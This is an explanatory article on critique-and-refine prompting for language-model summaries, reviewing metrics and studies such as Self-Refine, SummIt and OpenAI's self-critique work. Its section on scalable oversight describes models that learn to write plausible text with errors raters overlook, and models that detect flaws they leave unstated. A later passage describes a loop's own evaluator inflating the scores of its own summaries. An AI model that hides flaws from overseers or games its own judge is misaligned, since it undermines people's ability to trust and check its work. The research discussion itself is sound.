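# Critique-and-refine prompting for summaries by language models, compared with direct and extractive summaries

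## What critique-and-refine summarising is and how summaries are judged

In critique-and-refine prompting, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) writes a draft, lists the draft's faults and then rewrites the draft using that list. The model needs no extra training, only written instructions (prompts) for each pass. Summarising is an obvious task to try it on, because the model can check its draft against the source text.

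The alternatives to critique-and-refine are simpler. A direct summary is written by the model in a single pass, without critique or revision. An extractive summary consists only of sentences copied from the source, while an abstractive summary is newly written. Extract-then-generate combines the two by having the model select source sentences and then write a summary guided by them. A critique-and-refine loop usually takes more computation than any of these, so it is worthwhile only if its summaries are more accurate or more readable. Whether they are depends largely on how well the model can find faults in its own writing, which is called self-critique.

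### An invented example

Here is a short news item, invented for the purpose:

> The Old Mill Bridge closed to traffic on Monday after inspectors found cracks in two of its steel supports. The county engineer thinks the cracks formed during the January frost. Repairs will cost about £400,000 and take six weeks. The county will pay for them out of its road budget. Until the bridge reopens, buses will use the northern ring road. A petition for a second crossing has gathered 2,000 signatures.

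An extractive summary might copy the first and third sentences:

> The Old Mill Bridge closed to traffic on Monday after inspectors found cracks in two of its steel supports. Repairs will cost about £400,000 and take six weeks.

A direct summary might read like this:

> The Old Mill Bridge closed on Monday because of cracks in two steel supports. Repairs will take six months and cost about £400,000.

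It is shorter and reads well, but six weeks have become six months. In the next pass the model receives the news item and the draft, with the instruction to compare them claim by claim. A good critique would be:

> The second sentence gives six months for the repairs. The source gives six weeks. Replace "months" with "weeks".

The model then gets all three texts and writes the revision:

> The Old Mill Bridge closed on Monday because of cracks in two steel supports. Repairs will take six weeks and cost about £400,000.

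A second round might add the bus diversion, which matters to bus passengers who cross the bridge. By the third round there is little left to fix, but a model told to find faults may invent some. Revising past the point where human readers see improvement is called over-correction. The loop can also fail at the start. If the first critique misses "months", the error stays, and if it wrongly objects to the £400,000, the revision may introduce a new error.

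### The loop in general form

Let d be the source document, M the model, s a summary and c a critique. Each call to the model has its own prompt, left out here for brevity:

s₀ = M(d)

cₜ = M(d, sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = M(d, sₜ, cₜ)

The second and third lines repeat until a stopping rule ends the loop. The rule can be a maximum number of rounds, a score threshold or a signal in the critique that nothing needs changing.

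Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop this general form. They used one model with separate prompts for drafting, feedback and revising, each containing worked examples. The feedback examples steer the model towards criticism that is actionable (it proposes a concrete change) and specific (it identifies the phrase to change), such as "Replace 'months' with 'weeks'" rather than "Check the figures". The revision prompt also contains every earlier draft and critique, so that past mistakes stay in the model's context. They allowed at most four rounds and took the last draft as the answer.

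None of their seven tasks was summarisation, so the results apply to it only by analogy. They are still instructive because the gains varied so much between tasks. With GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, the score for writing a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts rose from 15% to 45%, and the mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Errors in mathematics were hard for the models to detect, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain grew to more than five points.

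Summarising involves both sorts of work. Adding a fact that the draft left out resembles the task with the 30 concepts, while noticing that the draft has changed weeks to months is closer to finding an error in a calculation. If the analogy holds, a critique-and-refine loop should improve a summary's coverage more than its accuracy. The analogy is imperfect because a critic can check a summary against its source but has no such text when checking a calculation.

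Madaan and colleagues also checked 70 cases from the code and mathematics tasks by hand, half of them failures. Most failures came from faulty feedback, which put the error in the wrong place in 33% of failures and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. Only 6% came from a bad revision after good feedback. In a third of the successes, the model repaired the draft even though the feedback was partly wrong.

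More rounds of revision helped, but each added less than the one before. Averaged over three models, the score on the concepts task rose from 29.0 for the first draft to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 after one, two and three rounds. In the acronym task, which had several criteria, a revision could improve one quality and damage another, so the feedback included a numerical score for each quality to help pick the best version.

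### What the loop costs

*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same procedure as a first draft followed by T rounds, each with one feedback call and one refinement call. This takes 1 + 2T calls, or seven for three rounds. Every call must include the source, because the model cannot check a claim against text that is not in the prompt. If the source is 6,500 tokens long (perhaps 5,000 words, since a token is a word or a piece of one), the model reads 6,500 source tokens for a direct summary and 7 × 6,500 = 45,500 for a first draft and three rounds.

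Besides the source, the model has to read earlier drafts and critiques. Suppose that each summary has 300 tokens and each critique 200. If the revision prompts carry the full history, as in Self-Refine, the model reads 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens of earlier work in the three revision calls, and 300 in each of the three critique calls. The total of 3,900 tokens is small compared with the source. The output grows more noticeably, from 300 tokens to 1,800, and the user waits longer because each call needs the result of the one before. A stop signal can avoid much of this, because the loop ends after two calls if the model finds nothing to change in its first critique.

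A loop that makes seven calls should be compared with several direct drafts, since the same number of calls could produce several drafts to choose from. Madaan and colleagues ran a version of this test with ChatGPT, comparing the refined output with four unrefined ones, and people preferred the refined output to all four.

### Faithfulness, coherence and coverage

A single grade leaves out too much, so summaries are usually rated separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected these four ratings from experts and crowd workers for 100 news articles and 16 summarising systems.

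Consistency is another word for faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports everything the summary says. *LLM for Comparative Narrative Analysis* (2025) repeats SummEval's definition, that a consistent summary "contains only statements that are entailed by the source document". This is stricter than requiring the summary to be true. If a summary of the bridge story gave 1931 as the year of construction, the date might be correct, but the summary would still be unfaithful because the article gives no date. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) calls such an addition an extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination distorts something in the source, as "six months" does. In that study of the systems of the time, more than 70% of single-sentence summaries had at least one kind of hallucination. Over 90% of the extrinsic ones were also false, so the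 stricter standard rarely penalised a true addition.

Coherence is the degree to which the sentences of a summary form an ordered, readable whole. The SummEval instructions contrast it with "a heap of related information". Coherence differs from fluency, which *OpeNLGauge* (2025) defines as the formal quality of individual sentences, so a summary of flawless sentences in random order would be fluent but incoherent.

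Coverage is the share of the source's important content that the summary includes. SummEval's relevance is a looser relative of it, since relevance also asks for unimportant content to stay out. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, call coverage completeness and turn it into a count. A person, or failing that a model, first lists the source's key facts, each a short sentence with a single piece of information. Then:

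faithfulness = summary sentences without a factual error ÷ all summary sentences

coverage = key facts found in the summary ÷ all key facts

A third score, conciseness, is the share of summary sentences that convey at least one key fact. In the paper's example, one sentence of a three-sentence summary is factually correct, so the summary scores 33% for faithfulness. It contains three of four key facts, which gives 75% for completeness, and two of its sentences convey key facts, which gives 66% for conciseness.

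The bridge story could have five key facts: the bridge has closed, its supports have cracks, repairs will take six weeks, they will cost about £400,000, and buses will take another route. The invented summaries then score as follows.

| Version | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive summary | 100% | 80% |
| Direct summary | 50% | 60% |
| Direct summary with its second sentence deleted | 100% | 40% |
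| First revision | 100% | 80% |
| Second revision, with the buses added | 100% | 100% |

Deleting a doubtful claim raises faithfulness as surely as correcting it and is easier, but in this example the deleted sentence also contained the cost of the repairs. A prompt that asks only for unsupported claims encourages such deletions, while one that asks only for omissions encourages longer summaries with more claims to get wrong. Coherence can change independently of faithfulness and coverage. If the extractive summary had copied the fourth sentence instead of the third, it would have included the phrase "pay for them", and "them" would have seemed to mean the steel supports. Unclear pronouns like this are typical of copied sentences.

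Real systems can also do well on one measure and poorly on another. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people checked summaries by eight models, sentence by sentence and key fact by key fact. On English documents, Google's Gemma 2 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o had nearly the same faithfulness scores, 87.0% and 86.1%, but Gemma scored 37.1% for coverage and GPT-4o scored 50.0%. Fabbri and colleagues print two summaries of an article about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. Experts gave one full marks for consistency but only 1.7 out of 5 for fluency, as it ended a sentence with "camera camera camera". The other scored 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. A fluent but inconsistent summary is more dangerous because the writing gives readers no sign that something is wrong.

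### How often summaries are wrong, and what errors do to readers

Outright contradictions have become fairly rare in news summaries. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) covers 41,331 summaries that Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet produced from 13,777 articles. A language model checked each sentence against the article. In the average summary, the article fully supported 82.8% of sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The model could neither confirm nor refute the other nearly 15%, so most of what remains to fix is unsupported material rather than plain error.

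Video is harder to summarise than text. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for summaries of short animated clips in which a car hits a pedestrian. Nineteen of the 20 summaries left out the collision. A critique limited to unsupported claims would not catch this failure of coverage.

The same researchers then tested how an inaccurate summary affects a witness's memory of an event. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), 331 people watched a clip of the accident and read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later. Some summaries were accurate and others had altered details. When asked about the clip afterwards, people who had read an accurate summary answered correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read an altered one. Telling people that an AI had written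 the summary did not reduce the effect.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes another experiment, in which people who read a misleading AI summary had only slightly more false memories than the control group, a difference that could have been due to chance. People who discussed the event with a misleading chatbot had the most false memories. Both experiments tested memory of events, not of documents that a reader can reopen. Still, few people reopen the document, because they ask for a summary to avoid reading it.

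### How the metrics work

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most experiments rely at least partly on automatic scores. Reference-based metrics compare a summary with one that a person wrote. ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that the two share, so it gives no credit for a good paraphrase and lowers the score very little for a small but serious error. If the corrected bridge summary were the reference, 22 of the 23 words in the faulty draft would match it. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar one in the reference, using numerical representations of meaning in context. This deals with paraphrase, but "weeks" and "months" occur in similar contexts, so the penalty for confusing them is likely to be small.

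Both metrics are also less reliable when the reference is faulty. Experts in the SummEval study gave one human-written reference 1.7 out of 5 for consistency and 2.0 for coherence. Another reference ended by inviting readers to click for the latest Manchester United news. The scores are a particularly poor guide to coherence. Fabbri and colleagues ranked the systems by expert rating and by metric, then measured the agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For coherence, ROUGE-1, which counts single words, reached 0.25, and the standard form of BERTScore reached 0.21.

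Automatic faithfulness metrics compare the summary with the source rather than with a reference summary. SummaC, a common metric, splits the source into sentences, uses a trained model to estimate whether each one entails each summary sentence, and combines the results. It can miss support that is spread over several sentences. For example, "The county will pay about £400,000" follows from the third and fourth sentences of the bridge story together, but from neither alone. AlignScore, FactCC and MiniCheck are other trained models for measuring faithfulness. A related group of metrics generates questions and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. Metrics that measure only faithfulness do not detect omissions, so a summary consisting of "The Old Mill Bridge closed on Monday" would pass.

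Song and colleagues compared such metrics with human faithfulness judgements on 2,246 summaries. The correlation was 0.32 for ROUGE-1, 0.01 for BERTScore, 0.83 for SummaC and 0.84 for G-Eval, which uses a language model (here GPT-4) as the judge. When whole systems were ranked by their average scores, the correlation for ROUGE-1 rose to 0.88, so a metric that correlates weakly on single summaries can still be useful for comparing methods. For BERTScore it was still poor, at −0.13. The ranking covered only nine systems, all older than today's models, and the metrics may be less reliable on subtler errors.

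An LLM judge is a language model that receives the source, the summary and a description of the quality to rate, and returns a score. In a typical prompt, printed in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026), the judge must write an analysis and then mark each of the four SummEval qualities from 1 to 5. The method is flexible enough to cover coherence, for which the other metrics offer little, but its results depend on the prompt's wording. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that G-Eval's fluency prompt used a scale of 1 to 3 and different criteria from those given to the human raters, and that such mismatches significantly lowered agreement with people. Coherence is a particular problem because the prompt defines it only as "the collective quality of all sentences". Song and colleagues consider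 that too vague even for human raters and left coherence out of their scheme, as did Min and colleagues. Claims that a method improves coherence therefore rest on weaker evidence than claims about faithfulness.

Min and colleagues also found systematic bias when models assessed their own summaries. The usual concern is self-bias, a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than an independent measure does. In a critique-and-refine loop, the same model may write, criticise, revise and score the summary. If the score rises from round to round, that may only mean that the summary has moved closer to the kind of text that model rates highly.

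## Early experiments with written feedback on summaries

In the 2022 experiments, people still did much of what the model does in a critique-and-refine loop. They wrote critiques for models to imitate or act on, and they judged the revised summaries.

The largest project of that year came from OpenAI and was mainly about scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise a model when they cannot check all of its work, rather than better summaries. OpenAI trained its models on human ratings of their output, but human raters miss flaws. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of a bug in a codebase and a factual error in a long essay. A model trained on such ratings may learn to write text that looks good but has errors people systematically overlook. Model-written critiques might help, because confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it.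 For a summary, confirming a fault may mean looking up one sentence of the source instead of reading the whole text.

People need help checking summaries for errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers marked what they thought were errors in short highlights of longer descriptions. Experts checked a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that workers who could not quickly find a fact in the source marked it as wrong.

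### Training a model to criticise summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied topic-based summarisation in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. A topic-based summary covers one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. OpenAI's contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, choosing questions that a keyword search would not answer. In one example, a model summarised the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention the video game setting, and the revised summary placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

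The contractors also supplied examples of judging whether a summary has a flaw, writing a critique, judging whether a critique is helpful, and revising a summary. The team then fine-tuned (trained further) five language models of differing ability, each on all of these tasks as well as summarising. The training data included about 15,000 critiques of topic-based summaries.

Each model could also estimate the probability that a summary has a flaw (the flaw score, which the paper calls critiqueability) and the probability that a critique is valid and useful (the helpfulness score). The helpfulness score was needed because some critiques were wrong. In one published sample, a summary of an article about Mike Pompeo, the former US secretary of state, had "principals" instead of "principles", and all five of the model's critiques concerned that word. Three gave the right spelling, while two proposed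 adding an "l" or an "a". The correct critiques had helpfulness scores between 0.58 and 0.73, and the wrong ones scored 0.13 and 0.15.

### What the critiques did for human checkers

Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques help people by asking contractors to list every flaw they could find in summaries of texts 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long. Some contractors worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the best model. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws and took little or no longer overall. The critiques raised the share of model-written summaries in which contractors found any flaw from 54% to 78%, and lowered the average rating of these summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra flaws were minor. Complaints about missing content increased the most, with a smaller increase in complaints about inaccuracies.

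To test whether people would simply accept whatever critique they saw, the team had contractors write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. Readers with help also wrote more critiques, and these were valid about as often. The contractors who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of them valid, compared with 73% of those written without help.

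In an earlier trial, contractors found more flaws when they had more model critiques: 0.74 per summary with none, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. A loop with only one critique per round may therefore miss flaws that would appear in further critiques from the same model.

Saunders and colleagues admit that the task was too easy to show the full value of such help, since a person can evaluate one of these summaries in only about ten minutes. OpenAI later tried the approach on computer code. According to *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people who reviewed code with a critic model called CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

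### Detecting a flaw and putting it into words

Better models' summaries are harder to criticise because they have fewer and subtler flaws. Contractors found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the summaries by the weakest models and in over 30% of those by the best. Even so, larger models' critiques of their own summaries were helpful more often, including when Saunders and colleagues counted only summaries in which people had found a flaw. The best model's critiques were still helpful much less often than people's.

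The team also asked whether a model can detect flaws that it does not mention. They had the model write two summaries for the same question and chose between them in two ways:

- by the flaw score, keeping the summary that the model considered less likely to be flawed;
- by critique, where the model criticised each summary, a person rated how valid and serious the critiques were, and the summary with the less serious critique won.

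For topic-based summaries, the flaw score picked better summaries than the critiques did, which means the model could detect more flaws than it put into words. This gap was about the same for small and large models. In artificial tasks, the gap varied. It also appeared in a logic puzzle, but the critiques worked better than the flaw score for addition and reading comprehension.

Saunders and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that models have relevant knowledge they do not express. This would be a problem for oversight, because a person can act only on flaws that the critique mentions. They also offer a more mundane explanation. The model may recognise the writing style of a contractor whose answers often attract criticism, and give a high flaw score without having found a particular flaw that it could describe.

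### People's feedback on Reddit summaries

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), a team based mainly at New York University, had people write the feedback and a model revise the summaries. They first tested which models could follow feedback at all. They gave versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 a sentence with up to ten insults and told them to remove up to three particular ones. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. A version with about 6.7 billion did so 8.7% of the time, and smaller ones about 1%. The test is crude, but the results agree with what Saunders and colleagues saw in summarisation, where refinement had little or no effect for small models.

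In the summarising experiment, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, summarised 100 Reddit posts. Two of the researchers wrote feedback on the summaries, and the model wrote 20 revisions of each. A program then chose the revision whose meaning was closest to the feedback. Two other team members, who had written no feedback, preferred the chosen revision to the draft 67% of the time, counting ties as half. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions and tested it on 100 new posts. One of the researchers preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 35% for InstructGPT's.

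These samples were small, and the researchers were judging their own method. A year later, they repeated the work on a larger scale in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023). They hired 31 experienced annotators and collected feedback on 5,000 posts for training and another 1,398 for development and testing. The data and evaluations cost about $40,000. For each summary, an annotator described the most important shortcoming. In the training set, 77% of the feedback was about coverage, 16% accuracy and 5% coherence, so the experiment mostly concerns adding missing content.

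The earlier fine-tuning result did not carry over. A model fine-tuned with 100 examples of feedback did worse than the instruction-following model that had written the drafts. With 5,000 examples, the fine-tuned model did better than the original, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the original model. The human summaries were also harder to beat than before, because the annotators had written new ones that people preferred to the Reddit users' own. The fine-tuned model matched them, at 50.8%, only when it generated 64 summaries per post and a second model trained on human preferences chose among them.

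Written feedback was also slow to produce. Annotators took 183 seconds on average to write it, compared with 196 seconds to write an ideal summary from scratch. This is a good reason to use model-written critiques, and later projects trained models on their own critiques.

### Refinement without feedback

A revised summary can be better than its draft even if the critique didn't help, because the model gets a second attempt and the prompt asks for something better. The control for this is refinement without feedback (also called direct refinement), in which the prompt gives the model the source and the draft and asks only for an improved summary. If this works as well as refinement with a critique, the critique has not contributed to the improvement.

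The control also matters for oversight, because people who cannot read every long text may have to rely on a model's critiques. A critique that makes no difference to the revision may not have identified a real fault, but the test is not conclusive. A model that has already detected a flaw can correct it without a critique, while a person may still need it pointed out.

The control in the 2022 experiment, revision without feedback, was weak because InstructGPT often just copied the draft. One post was by someone whose boyfriend had invited them to spend Mother's Day with his parents. Among other things, the feedback asked the model to mention that the couple had not yet talked about a future together and that the writer could not be with their own mother that day. The best revision with feedback included both points, while the revision without feedback only added a comma to the draft. Scheurer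 and colleagues found that feedback helped most when the draft was poor. Among drafts that the judges ranked fourth out of five summaries, revision with feedback won 83% of the time and revision without feedback won 49%, about the rate expected from copying the draft.

The larger experiment gave the control a better chance. Scheurer and colleagues had people compare the revisions with the drafts, and also check how often each kind of revision fixed the main fault named in the feedback:

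| Revision | Preferred to the draft | Fixed the main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With feedback | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With feedback, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

In the middle column, 50% would mean no improvement, so the plain request accounts for most of the gain in the first two rows. Feedback added 4.5 points, which is only about one and a half times the standard error of that difference if the two figures are independent. Feedback had a much clearer effect on whether the revision fixed the fault. The third row is harder to interpret because the team did not test a best of five without feedback.

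Length may also have influenced people's preferences. In a separate comparison, the longest of the five revisions beat a randomly chosen one 65% of the time, while the model's choice did so only 56% of the time. Most of the feedback asked for missing content, so longer summaries may have been better, but people may also have favoured them for being longer.

People wrote the feedback in both of these experiments, but Saunders and colleagues ran the control with a model's own critiques. For large models, refining the draft clearly improved it, with or without a critique. Refinement with a critique beat direct refinement only when the model wrote several critiques and kept the one with the highest helpfulness score. When direct refinement also got eight attempts, with the flaw score used to choose among them, it did about as well and possibly better. Writing eight new summaries and keeping the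 best was also competitive, and took roughly the same computation.

OpenAI reported that models improve their summaries more with good critiques than with none. But in an Alignment Forum post also called *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team noted that the critique-based revisions beat the drafts only about 60% of the time, and found this suggestive but not decisive. The post includes a randomly chosen example about a cricket tournament, in which the model responded to a critique about the missing winner by adding that Sri Lanka had won. The change is sensible, but it makes the summary longer, and it is unclear whether the extra detail is worth the space.

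Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, interpreted the same experiment as evidence for direct refinement and used direct refinement as a baseline in their own. They kept GPT-3 as the reviser and trained a separate critic, less than a two-hundredth of its size, on the OpenAI summaries and critiques. In the baseline, they replaced the critique with the fixed sentence "Improve the answer." The baseline revisions scored 54.3 on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with human-written summaries. Revisions using a critic trained to imitate human critiques scored 53.2. Further training, which rewarded the critic when the revision's ROUGE scores rose, increased this to 55.1. With critiques written by people, GPT-3's revisions scored 58.3.

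The trained critic's lead over the control is small and is on the kind of metric that the training rewarded. The human critiques' lead is more impressive, though it may partly come from the dataset, in which people wrote improved summaries alongside their critiques. Many of the machine critiques were repetitive or stated only that the answer was wrong and needed fixing, which is hardly more informative than the control. Others made the summary worse. For example, the imitation-trained critic criticized a summary of how a man called Gary felt about his life for not mentioning a friend coming to dinner. GPT-3 added the dinner, followed by the useless remark that "there are other examples of a friendship that are mentioned in the text".

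Even with newer models, whether a critique helps depends heavily on the critic. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had several Llama models revise summaries and used GPT-4 as the judge. Without a critique, the revision beat the draft 77.6% of the time. With critiques from seven existing models, the rate ranged from 63.4% to 87.8%, and for four of the seven it was lower than with no critique.

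*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested finding faults separately from fixing them on 1,000 hard problems in fields such as law and mathematics. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 points over five turns. When the researchers told the models which marking-checklist items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from under 19% to 98.4%. This feedback gives away much of the marking scheme, so we should not expect a critic without the checklist to match it. But the results show that these models could use a correct critique, and that their main difficulty was working out what to correct.

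## SummIt: repeated self-evaluation and revision with ChatGPT

In the feedback experiments of 2022, either people wrote the critiques or OpenAI trained a model to write them. *SummIt* (Zhang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) instead used only prompts to have ChatGPT summarise news articles, criticise the summaries and revise them until it had no more criticisms.

The experiment used gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model that OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Its scores therefore do not show what current models can do. But Zhang and colleagues measured the summaries in several ways, and the results differ so much between measures that they are still useful for judging later claims about refinement.

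### Two roles and five edits

SummIt has a summariser, which writes and revises, and an evaluator, which criticises. Both are the same model with different prompts, so the criticism is self-critique. The evaluator receives the article and the current summary, and returns a score from 1 to 5, a justification and suggestions for revision. It can suggest only five things:

- add a piece of information;
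- remove a piece of information;
- rephrase a piece of information;
- shorten the summary;
- keep the summary unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues found that this fixed list worked much better than letting the evaluator make any suggestion. They also instructed the evaluator to request only information that appears in the article and to keep the summary short. The loop ends when the evaluator outputs a stop signal, meaning that no further revision is needed, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

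Two features of the prompts matter for the results. First, the list has no "correct" option, so the evaluator would have to treat a factual error as something to remove or rephrase. The standard prompt also does not ask it to check the summary's claims against the article. Second, the summariser must follow every suggestion without comment, so it cannot reject a bad one. In Self-Refine, the model sometimes repaired a draft despite partly wrong feedback, but SummIt's prompt gives the summariser less freedom to do so.

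The main test used 1,000 randomly chosen articles from each of two news datasets. CNN/DailyMail (CNN/DM) pairs articles averaging 766 words with highlights of about 58 words. XSum pairs BBC articles of about 430 words with one-sentence summaries of about 23 words. The table compares ChatGPT's direct summaries with the refined ones. Both were produced with zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples.

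| Measure | CNN/DM, direct | CNN/DM, refined | XSum, direct | XSum, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 39.44 | 36.50 | 21.61 | 21.92 |
| LLM judge (1–5) | 3.46 | 4.33 | 3.47 | 4.24 |
| Human rating: coherence | 4.20 | 4.24 | 4.03 | 4.04 |
| Human rating: fluency | 4.36 | 4.50 | 4.40 | 4.35 |
| Human rating: relevance | 4.28 | 4.29 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| Human rating: consistency | 4.01 | 4.12 | 3.93 | 4.05 |
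| Human rating: conciseness | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.87 | 3.72 |
| Human rating: overall | 4.01 | 4.09 | 3.92 | 3.96 |
| Share of votes for best summary | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

### A judge from inside the loop

On CNN/DM, refinement lowered ROUGE-1 by almost three points and raised the LLM judge's score by 0.87. Zhang and colleagues blame the ROUGE results on the poor quality of the human-written references. That is a fair reason to distrust ROUGE, but it doesn't show that the revisions were better.

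The judge's score is weak evidence too, because the judge was also the evaluator in the loop. The summariser revised each summary using this evaluator's feedback, usually until the feedback included no more changes, so a high final score is almost guaranteed.

The published paper calls this score G-Eval, after the method in *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), and notes that it agrees with people better than other metrics do. That advantage depends on using GPT-4. On the SummEval ratings, Liu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.514 for GPT-4 and 0.401 for a GPT-3.5 model, which a smaller trained metric beat. They also warned that models could reinforce their own preferences if such scores were used to improve them. The scores are also not very stable. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that repeated judgements by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed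 with one another less than human experts did.

In an ablation on CNN/DM, Zhang and colleagues removed one permitted edit at a time. The full loop scored 4.33 with the evaluator, and the score fell to 3.98 without "add", 3.94 without "keep", 3.82 without "rephrase", 3.64 without "remove" and 3.55 without "shorten". The last is barely above the 3.46 of the direct summaries. The evaluator's prompt asks for short summaries, so it is no surprise that removing "shorten" lowered the score most. Human readers, however, found the refined summaries slightly less concise than the direct ones on both datasets.

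The evaluator's scores were even harder to interpret in a test on NEWTS, a dataset of 600 news articles with summaries on particular topics. A direct summary scored 1.06 from the evaluator. When the model first picked out short snippets related to the topic, the score was 1.16, and adding the loop raised it to 4.74. But by BM25, a measure of keyword overlap with the topic, the two steps helped about equally, with the score rising from 33.09 to 36.20 with the snippets and then to 39.11 with the loop. A measure based on similarity of meaning showed a somewhat larger benefit from the loop, but nothing close to the evaluator's increase of 3.58 points on a five-point scale. ROUGE-1 fell from 33.24 to 30.45 when the loop was added.

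Worked examples in the prompt also weakened the case for the loop, at least by ROUGE. On XSum, they raised ROUGE-1 from 21.61 to 23.96 for direct summaries, but only from 21.92 to 22.04 for refined ones. The refined summaries had a negligible lead without the examples and trailed by almost two points with them, though the evaluator still preferred the refined summaries by 0.75.

### What human readers thought

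People's overall ratings rose by only 0.08 on CNN/DM and 0.04 on XSum, while the evaluator's rose by 0.87 and 0.77, both on five-point scales. The human ratings for coherence hardly changed, and those for consistency (faithfulness) rose by 0.11 and 0.12, a modest improvement but a similar one on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent, although fluency and relevance fell slightly on XSum and conciseness fell on both datasets.

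The refined summaries did better in the preference test. Expert annotators picked the best of five summaries of the same article without knowing which system had written each one. Two were ChatGPT's direct and refined summaries, and the other three came from the older language models BART, T5 and PEGASUS. The refined summaries' share of the votes was 18 percentage points higher than the direct summaries' on CNN/DM and 14 points higher on XSum. Of the votes that went to either ChatGPT summary, the refined version won about 60% on each dataset.

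A forced choice can turn a small, consistent advantage into a clear majority, so the votes and the ratings need not conflict. Chance may also have affected the results. The paper does not say how many articles the human study used, but all ten preference shares are multiples of 0.02, which would fit 50 articles per dataset. With 50 articles, the refined summaries would have beaten the direct ones by 26 votes to 17 on CNN/DM and by 19 to 12 on XSum, and neither lead would be statistically significant.

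It is also unclear whether the critiques caused SummIt's gain. SummIt had no control in which ChatGPT revised its draft without feedback. When Scheurer and colleagues ran this control on Reddit posts, people preferred the revision to the draft 59.4% of the time, about the same as SummIt's 60%. The match may be a coincidence, since the models, texts and voting methods differ. But simply asking for a better summary could have produced much of SummIt's gain.

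### Fact triples and faithfulness

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the summaries more faithful by giving the model a list of facts from the article. They extracted the facts with OpenIE, a program that turns sentences into triples of subject, relation and object. For instance, it might extract (inspectors, found, cracks) and (repairs, will take, six weeks) from the bridge story. They prompted the summariser to base its summary on these triples and the evaluator to judge whether the summary followed them.

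SummIt scored the XSum summaries with two automatic faithfulness metrics, FactCC and DAE (dependency arc entailment). DAE splits a summary into grammatical links between words, such as the link between a verb and its object, and estimates whether the source supports each one.

| Method | FactCC | DAE | ROUGE-1 | Loop's evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct summary | 28.00 | 10.34 | 21.61 | 3.47 |
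| Refined summary | 36.00 | 33.02 | 21.92 | 4.24 |
| Direct summary with triples | 51.68 | 93.68 | 22.01 | 3.85 |
| Refined summary with triples | 47.24 | 90.36 | 19.72 | 4.95 |

Refinement on its own raised both faithfulness scores. Supplying the triples to a single pass raised them far more. Adding the refinement loop to the triples then lowered both scores, with FactCC falling from 51.68 to 47.24. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues label the single-pass rows "Init" and the refined rows "Final", so the single-pass summaries are the loop's own first drafts.

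The evaluator's score, however, rose from 3.85 to 4.95, almost the maximum, while FactCC, DAE and all three versions of ROUGE fell. By the evaluator's score alone, this run would seem the most successful in the table.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that refinement with the triples makes summaries more faithful "without compromising the quality of the summaries". The claim about faithfulness holds when the baseline is a summary without triples, since 47.24 is well above both 28.00 and 36.00. But that gain came from the triples. When both methods had triples, a single pass did better than the loop and took much less computation. The claim about quality depends on the loop's own evaluator, since ROUGE-1 fell by more than two points.

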